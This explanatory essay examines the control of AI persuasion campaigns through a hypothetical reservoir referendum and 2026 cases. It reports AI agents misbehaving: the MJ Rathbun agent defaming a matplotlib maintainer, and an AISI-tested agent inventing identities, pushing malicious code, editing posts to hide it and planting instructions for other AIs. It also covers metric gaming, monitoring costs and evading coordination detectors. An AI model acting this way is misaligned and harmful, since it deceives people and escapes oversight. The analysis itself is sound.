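Instructions tend to leave out what seems too obvious to write down. The company's managers would be appalled if the system hinted to a pensioner that a no vote would put her at the back of the queue in a drought. A new employee would probably know not to do this, so nobody thinks to tell the system. The instructions may also pass through several firms. CBS News reports that Convos.ai, which runs chatbots that text voters, sometimes works directly with campaigns and sometimes with consultancies like Vector Political.

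The measured target can then reward the wrong thing. Suppose the company tries out two versions of its system on 1,000 residents each. One version looks for opponents, raises their average score from 30 to 45 and wins 50 votes. The other chats mostly with supporters, raises their score from 85 to 87 and wins none. If the company compares the final scores, it will choose the version that wins no votes. Comparing the change in score would fix this, but the system might still do well by wearing people down until they agree just to end the conversation. (There is no sign that Convos.ai trains its chatbot to raise the score it gives each voter.)

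Even with a sensible target, a system can pick a bad message by luck. Suppose the charity's system writes 20 versions of a message and tests each on 20 residents, and every version has a one-in-five chance of getting a reply from each resident. The average version will get four replies, but the luckiest will typically get seven or eight. If that version exaggerates how rare the wetland is, the system will send the exaggeration to the whole town, even though the exaggeration did nothing to attract replies.

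Misleading messages sometimes work better than truthful ones. In El and Zou's simulation, models that learned from an audience's choices usually became less truthful. An operator that looks only at the scores would see this as an improvement.

### How campaign vendors keep control

A chatbot restricted to material the campaign has approved is less likely to invent a policy or repeat something from a rival's website, but it can still present an unfair selection of true facts. The claim that Convos.ai's chatbot never strays from its material comes from the company's founder.

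Limits on what the chatbot may say about itself also leave some room for misunderstanding. CBS News tried a Convos.ai demonstration in which a mock Trump campaign chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team". In another demonstration, the reporters asked whether they were talking to a campaign worker, and the chatbot described itself as "a digital assistant". A voter who didn't ask could easily have taken the "Agent" for a person.

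The second bot that checks Vector's answers slows the replies down, but it should catch many simple mistakes, such as a wrong date for a rally. If both bots use the same model, though, they may make the same mistakes. A bot that checks only facts would approve an accurate message that bullies the resident.

Campaigns can also read the conversations. The campaign of Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate, receives every chat, with a summary and a score. Marty Santalucia of Vector watched live as a woman texted with a chatbot for 30 to 45 minutes and then told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism. When the chatbot asked why she had shared so much, she replied that she had never told anyone before. The chatbot had listened well, as Vector designed it to. But a campaign might not want to be responsible for a confession like that, and a partner in the firm can't watch every conversation.

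### What does it cost to read everything?

If someone takes three minutes to read each of Vector's 35,000 conversations, the work will take 1,750 hours:

35,000 × 3 minutes = 105,000 minutes = 1,750 hours

That is about 44 weeks of full-time work for one person. At $20 an hour, it would cost $35,000, or a dollar per conversation, which is about 20 times what the chatbot in the Meta ad experiment cost to run. Parsi's campaign, with about 400 conversations, would need 20 hours.

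Three minutes is probably too short to read a long conversation. If 15% of the conversations are the hour-long kind that Santalucia describes and take 15 minutes each to read, while the rest take three, the total reading time rises to 2,800 hours.

Reading a random sample takes much less work, but how much less depends on how rare the problem is. The table assumes the reader recognises a bad conversation when she sees one.

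| Bad conversations among the 35,000 | Conversations to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | About 300 | 15 |
| 35 | About 2,900 | 145 |
| 1 | 33,250 | About 1,660 |

Sampling is therefore good for finding habits, such as regularly overstating the risk of drought, but it will probably miss a single conversation in which the system threatens somebody, which newspapers may report. In either case, the person reading the sample finds the problem only after the resident has received the message.

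### IntelEye's experiment

Some operators barely try to control their systems' messages. IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies in the New York Times' September 2026 article on autonomous influence campaigns, bought about 10,000 social media accounts and put agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek in charge of them. About 1,000 of the accounts were active, and they commented on posts and tried to start conversations before the Israeli election, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Some accounts supported Prime Minister Netanyahu and others opposed him. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the model had chosen the topics and wording.

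Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign. According to The Times of Israel, he told the New York Times it was "defensive research and testing", meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to make such misuse easier to detect. He conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about it. A Meta spokesperson described it as an apparently coordinated attempt to create fake accounts on several platforms, and said that Meta's automated systems had removed most of them.

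The posts on both sides fit Sellek's account fairly well, since a client who wanted Netanyahu re-elected is unlikely to have paid for attacks on him. But they would also fit an operator who only wanted replies and didn't care which side got them. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, Sellek said the accounts had little success in engaging users. Whatever the purpose, Israelis were reading political messages that nobody at the company had chosen.

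The sophisticated Israeli commercial operation in Meta's August report was probably separate from IntelEye, although Ynet suggests they were the same. Meta describes a business that ran influence campaigns for several clients and targeted eight countries, including France and the United States but not Israel. The Times of Israel also treats the two as separate.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

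In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The project was meant to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself.

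The dispute began when the agent proposed a small change to make the library faster, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. The agent had researched his background first, and the post accused him of rejecting the code only because an AI had written it.

The operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared. They had told the agent to find projects, submit code and check for mentions of itself on GitHub, the site where the software's developers work. After that, they mostly sent short messages such as "Respond how you want". The agent also had a personality file, which had instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Its main rule was not to be "an asshole". Apart from leaking private information, everything else was "fair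 game". The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, so the operator may not have written every line.

It is fairly easy to see how these instructions led to the post, though none of them told the agent to attack anybody. The agent had to get its code accepted and never back down, and somebody refused the code. A ban on being unpleasant is also a weak limit if the agent can describe the attack as standing up to discrimination. In the reservoir town, the charity could cause the same trouble by telling its system to be passionate about the wetland and stand up to bullies. The system might then publish a blog post attacking a farmer who told it to stop texting him.

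The evidence that nobody directed the attack is decent but incomplete. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours in. This suggests software was running the account, but the operator could still have asked for the post. Shambaugh came to believe the operator's denial. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more cautious. It calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents.

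The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but let it run for six days after the post appeared. The operator says that when the agent mentioned the negative feedback, they told it to "act more professional". They had switched the agent between models from several developers so that no single company could see everything it did. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, so its post seems to have persuaded some readers.

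### Persuasion that nobody asked for

An AI system can start persuading people even when its operator has given it a different job. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found this in July 2026 while testing models' hacking skills on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the actions on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

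Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos agent.

That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

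The agents worked under unusual conditions. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agents to think they couldn't succeed without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. It is unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and they might have behaved differently if they had been sure.

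AISI had not told the agents whether they could deceive people. It says a warning against deception had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The water company could make the same mistake. If its system found that residents ignored the company but listened to their neighbours, inventing neighbours would be an effective way to win votes.

The incident also shows that an operator can stop a system quickly but be slow to notice that it needs stopping. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents' actions in real time. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An ordinary text message from a persuasion system wouldn't set off that kind of alert. Campaign chatbots can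 hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News. At 2,000 a day, a similar three-day delay would mean 6,000 conversations before anyone intervened.

### How a rival makes control harder

A rival can add to the work of checking just by giving residents more to ask about. Suppose the company has an employee approve every message before it goes out, and she can approve 20 an hour on average. If drafts arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from draft to approval:

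time in hours = 1 / (20 − drafts per hour)

At 15 drafts an hour, approval takes an average of 12 minutes. If the farmers then send a message about leaking pipes and the number of drafts rises to 19 an hour, the average rises to an hour. At 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing. The company could hire a second employee, which would cut the average at 19 drafts from an hour to about four minutes, or it could let the system send messages without approval.

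For a small campaign, the extra employee is clearly better. But a system that holds 2,000 conversations a day, with ten messages to approve in each, needs 20,000 approvals a day. Spread evenly over ten hours, that would take 100 employees, and busy periods would require more. If the farmers drop human approval and the company keeps it, the company has to pay for those staff, reach fewer people or reply more slowly.

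Slow replies may not harm the company much. People are used to waiting for texts, and the persuasive effect of a conversation fades over weeks, so an hour's delay is unlikely to decide many votes. Speed matters more in a public argument, where the farmers could post three accusations before the company has approved an answer to one. Meta expects "operational scale and adaptation speed" to matter more than the quality of content in the next phase of influence operations. But Meta was writing about covert networks and the people trying to stop them, so its forecast only indirectly supports the idea that rival campaigns will abandon human checks.

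A rival could also attack the company's control directly. Volunteers for the farmers might pose as undecided residents and question the company's chatbot until it said something foolish, then publish a screenshot. The AISI agents used a more technical attack, planting hidden instructions where they thought other AI systems might read and follow them. Restricting a chatbot to approved material partly protects it from instructions on web pages, but it still has to read whatever residents send it.

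### Will fear of embarrassment restrain campaigns?

There is a good argument that ordinary campaigns will control their systems because they have a lot to lose. A candidate whose chatbot insults a voter could lose far more votes from the news coverage than the chatbot would win. Katie Harbath, a technology consultant who used to work in Republican politics, told CBS News that campaigns still seemed to be experimenting.

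Parsi's campaign is an encouraging example. He said using the chatbot was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. His team tells voters at the start that they are texting with a chatbot, and it planned to follow up with human callers. He personally phoned everyone who had expressed concern about the tool and many of the voters it had rated as strongly opposed to him. From these calls he could also learn what the chatbot had been saying, which its scores alone wouldn't have shown him.

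Embarrassment works only if people know whom to blame, and it may work only after the damage is done. When the news site Ars Technica covered the matplotlib dispute, its senior AI reporter used AI and published invented quotes attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew who was responsible. The agent's operator also apologised, but anonymously and with no reputation at stake.

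In the reservoir town, the water company and the foreign state would differ in the same way. The company has customers, so it has a reason to pay for the extra staff. The state can hide behind invented residents, and an outrageous post from one of its accounts may even help it spread distrust.

The other campaigns are probably least restrained on the last evening before the vote, because a false message sent then can still change votes, and the newspaper that exposes it won't appear until the polls have opened.

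## Can anyone control all the campaigns together?

Nobody can control all the AI campaigns in a contest at once. Developers, platforms and governments can each stop some of them, but no international body can order any of them to stop. In the reservoir town, the water company and the farmers' group would probably obey a court. The foreign state wouldn't, and if it runs an open-weight model, no developer can cut off its access either.

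Controlling a campaign takes four powers. Seeing it means knowing that it exists and what messages it sends. Attributing it means identifying the operator. Stopping it means cutting off its model, its accounts or its money. Changing its course means getting it to continue differently, for example by correcting a false claim. Someone can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a phone company can block a number without knowing who was texting from it.

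| | See | Attribute | Stop | Change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whatever operators ask their own models to do | Sometimes | Ban accounts, except where the model is open-weight | Decide what the model will argue and how accurately |
| Platforms | Posts and accounts on their own service | Link accounts to each other, and sometimes to an operator | Remove accounts | Label or limit messages |
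| Governments | What intelligence agencies and courts can obtain | Often better than anyone else | Fines, seizures and sanctions, mostly at home | Require disclosure |
| International bodies | What their members share | Publish joint findings | No power | Recommend standards |

The power to change a campaign's course is often the most useful one, because many campaigns are legitimate. Few people would want to ban the farmers from arguing against the reservoir, but many might want the farmers' AI system to send fewer messages.

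### Developers

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can spot a campaign early. The Florida station WDBO reports that social media companies can detect an influence operation once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic says it may see one while the operators are still building it.

Opposing campaigns have even used the same model, Anthropic's Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three propaganda operations aligned with the Iranian state and one linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), an Iranian opposition group. Both sides targeted people inside Iran. The state-aligned operators turned government intelligence bulletins into posts that seemed to come from ordinary citizens or foreign writers. The MEK-linked operators used an AI agent to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations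 with his contacts.

Anthropic banned the accounts on both sides, which cut them off from Claude. But the state-aligned operators could still pay for promotion on Iranian channels, and the MEK's political wing still had its television and radio outlets. Anthropic is the main source for all of this, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check.

Banned operators often come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the operators had returned and were also using other companies' AI tools. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 1,500 fake headlines that supported the Awami League, a party out of power. Developers can make this harder by sharing information. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account writing Kenyan political tweets in batches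 of 50.

A model can also refuse a request. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But an operator who is refused may switch to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who had used more than one AI model.

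Identifying who is behind the accounts is harder, especially when a contractor runs them for a client. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) describes a service that used Claude to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X. Anthropic traced the service to a technology company in Istanbul but did not identify the client, who could hire another firm.

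OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation that would have lost little without ChatGPT. The operators mostly used it to write reports for their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Much of the deception relied on older methods. The operators claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After Polish news covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

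OpenAI gave this operation the second-highest rating on an impact scale, above any other operation it had disrupted, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators also ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators' internal reports are unreliable evidence because they had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

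Developers have almost none of these powers over an open-weight model. They can't see what anyone does with a downloaded copy, and an operator can remove its safeguards. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns that the New York Times reported in September 2026 used open-weight models, as did the Israeli company IntelEye.

### Could a developer decide who wins?

Giving developers more control would create a different danger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* warns that developers already have leverage because they decide which positions their models will argue for. More control would add to that leverage.

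An outright refusal would be easier to notice than a small change in how the model argues. Suppose the company and the farmers rent the same model, and an update makes it add a few more caveats when arguing against infrastructure. The farmers' conversations now move people by 10 points, while the company's still move them by 13. If each side reaches half the town, average opinion shifts by 1.5 points towards the reservoir. The developer might not have intended this or even know about it.

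An auditor could look for such a tilt by measuring how well a model persuades people toward each side of many issues. A gap wouldn't prove bias, since one side may have better arguments. The gap would be more suspicious if it appeared after an update, or if other developers' models didn't have it.

Control by developers also raises a question of legitimacy. WDBO quotes the objection that deciding what is safe involves "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". A developer might reasonably refuse to help anyone invent voters, but it has no obvious authority to decide whether a valley should flood.

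Competition between developers is probably the best protection. If one company's model argued poorly for the farmers, the farmers could switch to another's. Open-weight models also help because the farmers can use one to get around a biased developer, though the foreign state can also use one to get around a ban. As developers become better able to shut out the foreign state, they also become better able to shut out the farmers.

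A developer can improve every campaign that uses its model, without choosing between them, by making the model more accurate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### Platforms

Platforms find covert campaigns largely by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. Software can compare the behavior of every pair of accounts, including what they share and when they post, and flag pairs whose similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Investigators then check whether the flagged accounts are part of the same campaign.

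This works best against one large campaign. Suppose the town has 50,000 social media accounts and 500 of them are fake. The software catches every pair of accounts run by the same operator, but it also wrongly flags one unrelated pair in a million. There are about 1.25 billion pairs, so it raises roughly 1,250 false alarms.

| Who runs the 500 fake accounts | Pairs with the same operator | Share of flagged pairs that are really linked |
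|---|---|---|
| One operator | 124,750 | 99% |
| 10 operators with 50 accounts each | 12,250 | 91% |
| 100 operators with 5 accounts each | 1,000 | 44% |
| 500 operators with 1 account each | 0 | 0% |

The town has as many fake accounts in the last row as in the first, but they no longer share anything the software can find. Investigators could do better with the groups of five by looking for sets of accounts that all match each other, which hardly ever occur by chance. However, the accounts of a family or a choir might also all match.

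Rival campaigns are also hard to link to one another because they make different claims and have separate staff and budgets. If a resident gets 400 messages about the reservoir, the problem is the total, and no single sender is responsible for that. An honest campaign that sent 20 of them hasn't broken any rule against fake accounts.

Even real overlap between campaigns may be weak evidence that they are connected. An X account in one operation had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in an earlier Chinese operation had also shared, but OpenAI judged that this was not enough to establish a connection.

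Meta's removals in 2026 fit this pattern. In August it reported removing both pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian networks, each as a separate case. This treats both sides equally, but it doesn't limit how many legitimate campaigns reach the same people.

AI is also making individual campaigns harder to detect. Schroeder and colleagues point out that AI agents can vary their language and posting times, so they no longer look like copies. The researchers want platforms to continuously monitor for coordination, with public audits, but they expect attackers to learn to imitate real grassroots movements. Platforms may also lack motivation to look hard, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

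### Governments

The EU has the most extensive rules, and three sets of them now apply.

| Rule | Applies since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, where these distort behaviour and cause significant harm or are likely to |
| Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising | 10 October 2025 | Political ads must carry a label and name their sponsor, and targeting with personal data generally requires explicit consent |
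| AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must tell people that they are AI unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it |

If the reservoir town were in the EU, these rules would miss much of what the campaigns do. Article 5 wouldn't ban their loaded statistics, and Article 50 would require the company's chatbot to disclose that it is AI, but not that it is meant to win a yes vote. The advertising rules require such disclosure but don't cover AI chatbots, according to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The AI Act also classifies systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

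Strict rules can also reduce legitimate campaigning. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in 2025 rather than comply with the new regulation. Small charities that relied on cheap Facebook ads lost a way to reach voters, while covert accounts that never bought ads were unaffected.

The US has mostly left disclosure to the states. By the end of 2025, about 28 of them had laws on AI-generated deepfakes in elections. Many require a label, and some ban deceptive fakes shortly before a vote. These laws mainly cover fake images, audio and video, so they don't affect a chatbot that texts voters. Since July 2019, California has banned the use of bots that pose as humans to influence votes, but the ban covers websites and apps rather than ordinary text messages.

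The federal government has meanwhile closed most of the units that dealt with foreign influence:

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to renew it, and its small successor closed in April 2025.
- The attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
- The director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

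Supporters of the closures say the units had put pressure on Americans' speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the State Department office of working to censor Americans. Critics reply that fewer people are now looking for foreign campaigns and warning the companies they target. The government can still detect some foreign activity, since US officials described Iranian and Chinese agents to the New York Times in September 2026.

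Unlike companies, governments can seize servers and charge operators with crimes. In July 2024, for example, the US Justice Department disrupted a Russian bot farm with 968 X accounts (Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*). But a government has little power over operators abroad, and it may be running a campaign itself. Schroeder and colleagues say that politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, so they may not want to restrict tools that help them win.

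### Does it help to tell people what a chatbot wants?

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, and how, can halve its effect, but telling them only that it is an AI barely reduces it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults between 26 and 31 July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply.

Each participant rated one of 60 policy proposals, exchanged at least two rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers said the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, a version of GPT-5.6 instructed to persuade with facts and hide that it was trying to persuade. The researchers varied only what people saw on the screen around the chat.

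| What participants saw | People | Average rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

These figures are the changes in people's ratings from before to after the chat, so they can't be compared exactly with the persuasive effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which subtracted the change in a control group. The comparison between the three groups is still solid because the researchers randomly assigned people to them and preregistered the analysis.

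The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to one, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. So Article 50 may add little in conversations like these, although a label could still help in a social media feed, where people often can't tell who wrote a post.

The fuller disclosure made people argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. They didn't leave early, but the study required two rounds of messages. In real life, many people might close the chat as soon as they read such a notice.

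It isn't clear which part of the notice made the chatbot less persuasive. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal, which gave people a reason to distrust the chatbot. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to reveal, so it might lose much less than half its effect. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had been especially persuasive before, and the effect of the notice may wear off as people get used to it.

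The big advantage of requiring such notices in the reservoir town is that the rule would weaken the company's and the farmers' systems alike, without anyone having to decide which of them was right. But the foreign state would ignore the rule, so its messages would keep their full effect. Residents might even trust a message more because it had no notice. A 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the ones that didn't.

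### Would an international observatory help?

Countries already share some information about influence operations, for example through the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, which began in 2018. None of these arrangements gives anyone the power to order an operator to stop a campaign.

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups, charities and multilateral institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports. An impartial international team would investigate severe cases that cross borders. Regulators could use the findings to impose fines or sanctions. Marcus and colleagues stress that governments shouldn't run the observatory, and that it should only determine whether what looks like a group of independent people is really a coordinated swarm, without ruling on who is right.

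The observatory could be a more trusted way to detect campaigns and identify who is behind them. A finding from a dozen universities in different countries would be harder to dismiss than one from a rival government or a company protecting its reputation. The observatory would still depend on data that platforms are reluctant to share, so Marcus and colleagues want laws that guarantee researchers access. It would also need protection from political pressure. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped analyse the French and Russian networks in the Central African Republic, shrank sharply in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation.

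The proposal also targets swarms with one operator. In the reservoir town, the observatory could reveal that 300 worried neighbours were all run by the foreign state. If the company and the farmers were both honest, it would have nothing to report about them, even if their campaigns were exhausting everyone. It could be more useful if it also counted how many campaigns reach the same people.

Schroeder and colleagues also propose an "AI shield" that users could turn on to label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm. They suggest that platforms could stop paying for fake engagement, app stores could remove platforms that refuse to follow detection rules, and developers could test how persuasive their models are before release.

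Rival campaigns could exploit the shields, which would learn partly from users' reports. The company's supporters would have a strong incentive to report the farmers' posts as fake. Schroeder and colleagues recognise that swarms could abuse the shields in the same way. They also warn that governments could use badly written detection rules to punish platforms they dislike.

### Is defensive AI messaging just another campaign?

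A defensive AI system that tries to change what residents believe is a persuasion system too. If the town council used one against the foreign state's claim that the vote was rigged, it would be running the fifth campaign in town. It would need to be very careful, because a council that favours the reservoir could easily start treating the farmers' arguments as misinformation.

Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most dangerous of their countermeasures, since a government could use it to suppress dissent. They would allow it only under independent oversight, with public criteria for what counts as manipulation and a clear watermark on every message. They say it should respond to verified manipulation and send few messages, because too many would drown out people. But they also suggest warning communities before a campaign takes hold, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for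 verified manipulation.

There are good reasons to want something like this. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI that rebutted specific false claims more than undid the damage those claims had done. Somebody also has to correct claims that no rival has a reason to correct. A council could, for example, answer a question about how it counts votes without taking a position on the reservoir.

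But honest defenders would be at a disadvantage. Schroeder and colleagues note that they can't use deception or impersonation, and that platforms often reward outrage over accuracy. Being open about their purpose might also make them less persuasive. If a defensive system lost half its effect, as the chatbot in the UK experiment did, it would move people by about 6 points, while a covert opponent could still move them by 13. A defensive system would probably lose less than half, though, because it would have no hidden aim to reveal.

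The council could instead publish a list of the fake accounts, with an explanation of how it identified them, and leave the newspaper, the charity and residents' own assistants to pass it on. This would be slower but less intrusive, because the council wouldn't need its own chatbot in anybody's messages.

### Limits that need no central controller

Some limits work without anyone judging which campaigns are honest or which accounts belong together. They make it harder to pretend to be many people or more expensive to send many messages. Unlike a truce, they don't need the campaigns' agreement.

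One example is proof that an account belongs to a human. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, then gives her a digital credential. When she opens an account, she uses her phone to prove to the platform that she holds a credential and hasn't already used it there. With suitable cryptography, the platform doesn't learn who she is. Marcus and colleagues want platforms to require such "verified-yet-anonymous" credentials for interactions that reach many people.

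The foreign state would now have to borrow or buy 300 real people's credentials to invent 300 residents. At £50 each, these would cost only £15,000, but any seller might tell a journalist. The scheme also has drawbacks for honest people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that attackers can hijack verified accounts.

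The identifiers that Hammond and colleagues suggest for AI agents could work in a similar way. The charity would register its agent with an issuer that records who is responsible for it. The agent would sign each message with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. If the agent lied or sent too many messages, residents' assistants could block it, and the issuer could withdraw its registration. But registration does little by itself, because a dishonest operator can leave its agent unregistered and have it pose as a person. People would therefore also need some way to prove they are human, which is a lot to ask just to send a message.

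Charging senders a fee doesn't require anyone to identify them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees. An ordinary resident would hardly notice a fee of £1 a month, but someone with 10,000 fake accounts would pay £10,000. That could deter a small marketing firm but probably not a state.

A refundable deposit would target unwanted messages more precisely. A sender might put down ten cents per text and get it back only if the recipient joins the conversation. Ace Parsi's campaign, which sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, would have lost about $2,260, or $5.65 per conversation. A campaign that texted only people who wanted to hear from it would lose almost nothing. The deposit works the same way whether the texts come from one operator or a hundred, so it would work even where coordination detectors fail.

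Such limits can't correct a false claim, and a campaign with enough money can pay to repeat one. Central control could in principle remove the claim for everyone within minutes, but it would do far more damage if the controller made a mistake or had a stake in the result.

### Free-speech objections

The main objection to central control is that somebody gets to decide which political arguments people may hear. A government might block foreign swarms first and its domestic critics later. In the US, the First Amendment limits laws that restrict political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. The amendment doesn't stop developers or platforms from setting their own rules, but a handful of companies with the same rules could silence a cause almost as effectively as a government could.

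Limits without a controller also raise objections. Anonymous speech protects whistleblowers and dissidents, who may not trust an issuer's promise to keep their names secret. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, ruling in favour of Margaret McIntyre, who had handed some out to oppose a local school tax. A resident of the reservoir town who works for the water company might have just as good a reason to oppose the reservoir anonymously.

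Charges favour campaigns with more money. A fee that barely affects the water company might silence a retired teacher with a list of 2,000 neighbours. The Supreme Court struck down a town's licence fee for door-to-door religious canvassing in 1943, so a compulsory charge on political messages would probably face a court challenge. A free allowance of, say, 100 messages a week would help the teacher, but every fake account would get it too unless the town required proof of identity.

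Limits that recipients choose themselves are easier to defend. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a sender's mail, reasoning that nobody has a right to press unwanted material on someone at home. A resident who tells her AI assistant to let through only three campaign messages a week would be doing much the same, and every campaign could still reach her neighbours. But the assistant would have to choose which three, and if most of the town used the same assistant, its developer could decide which campaigns got through.
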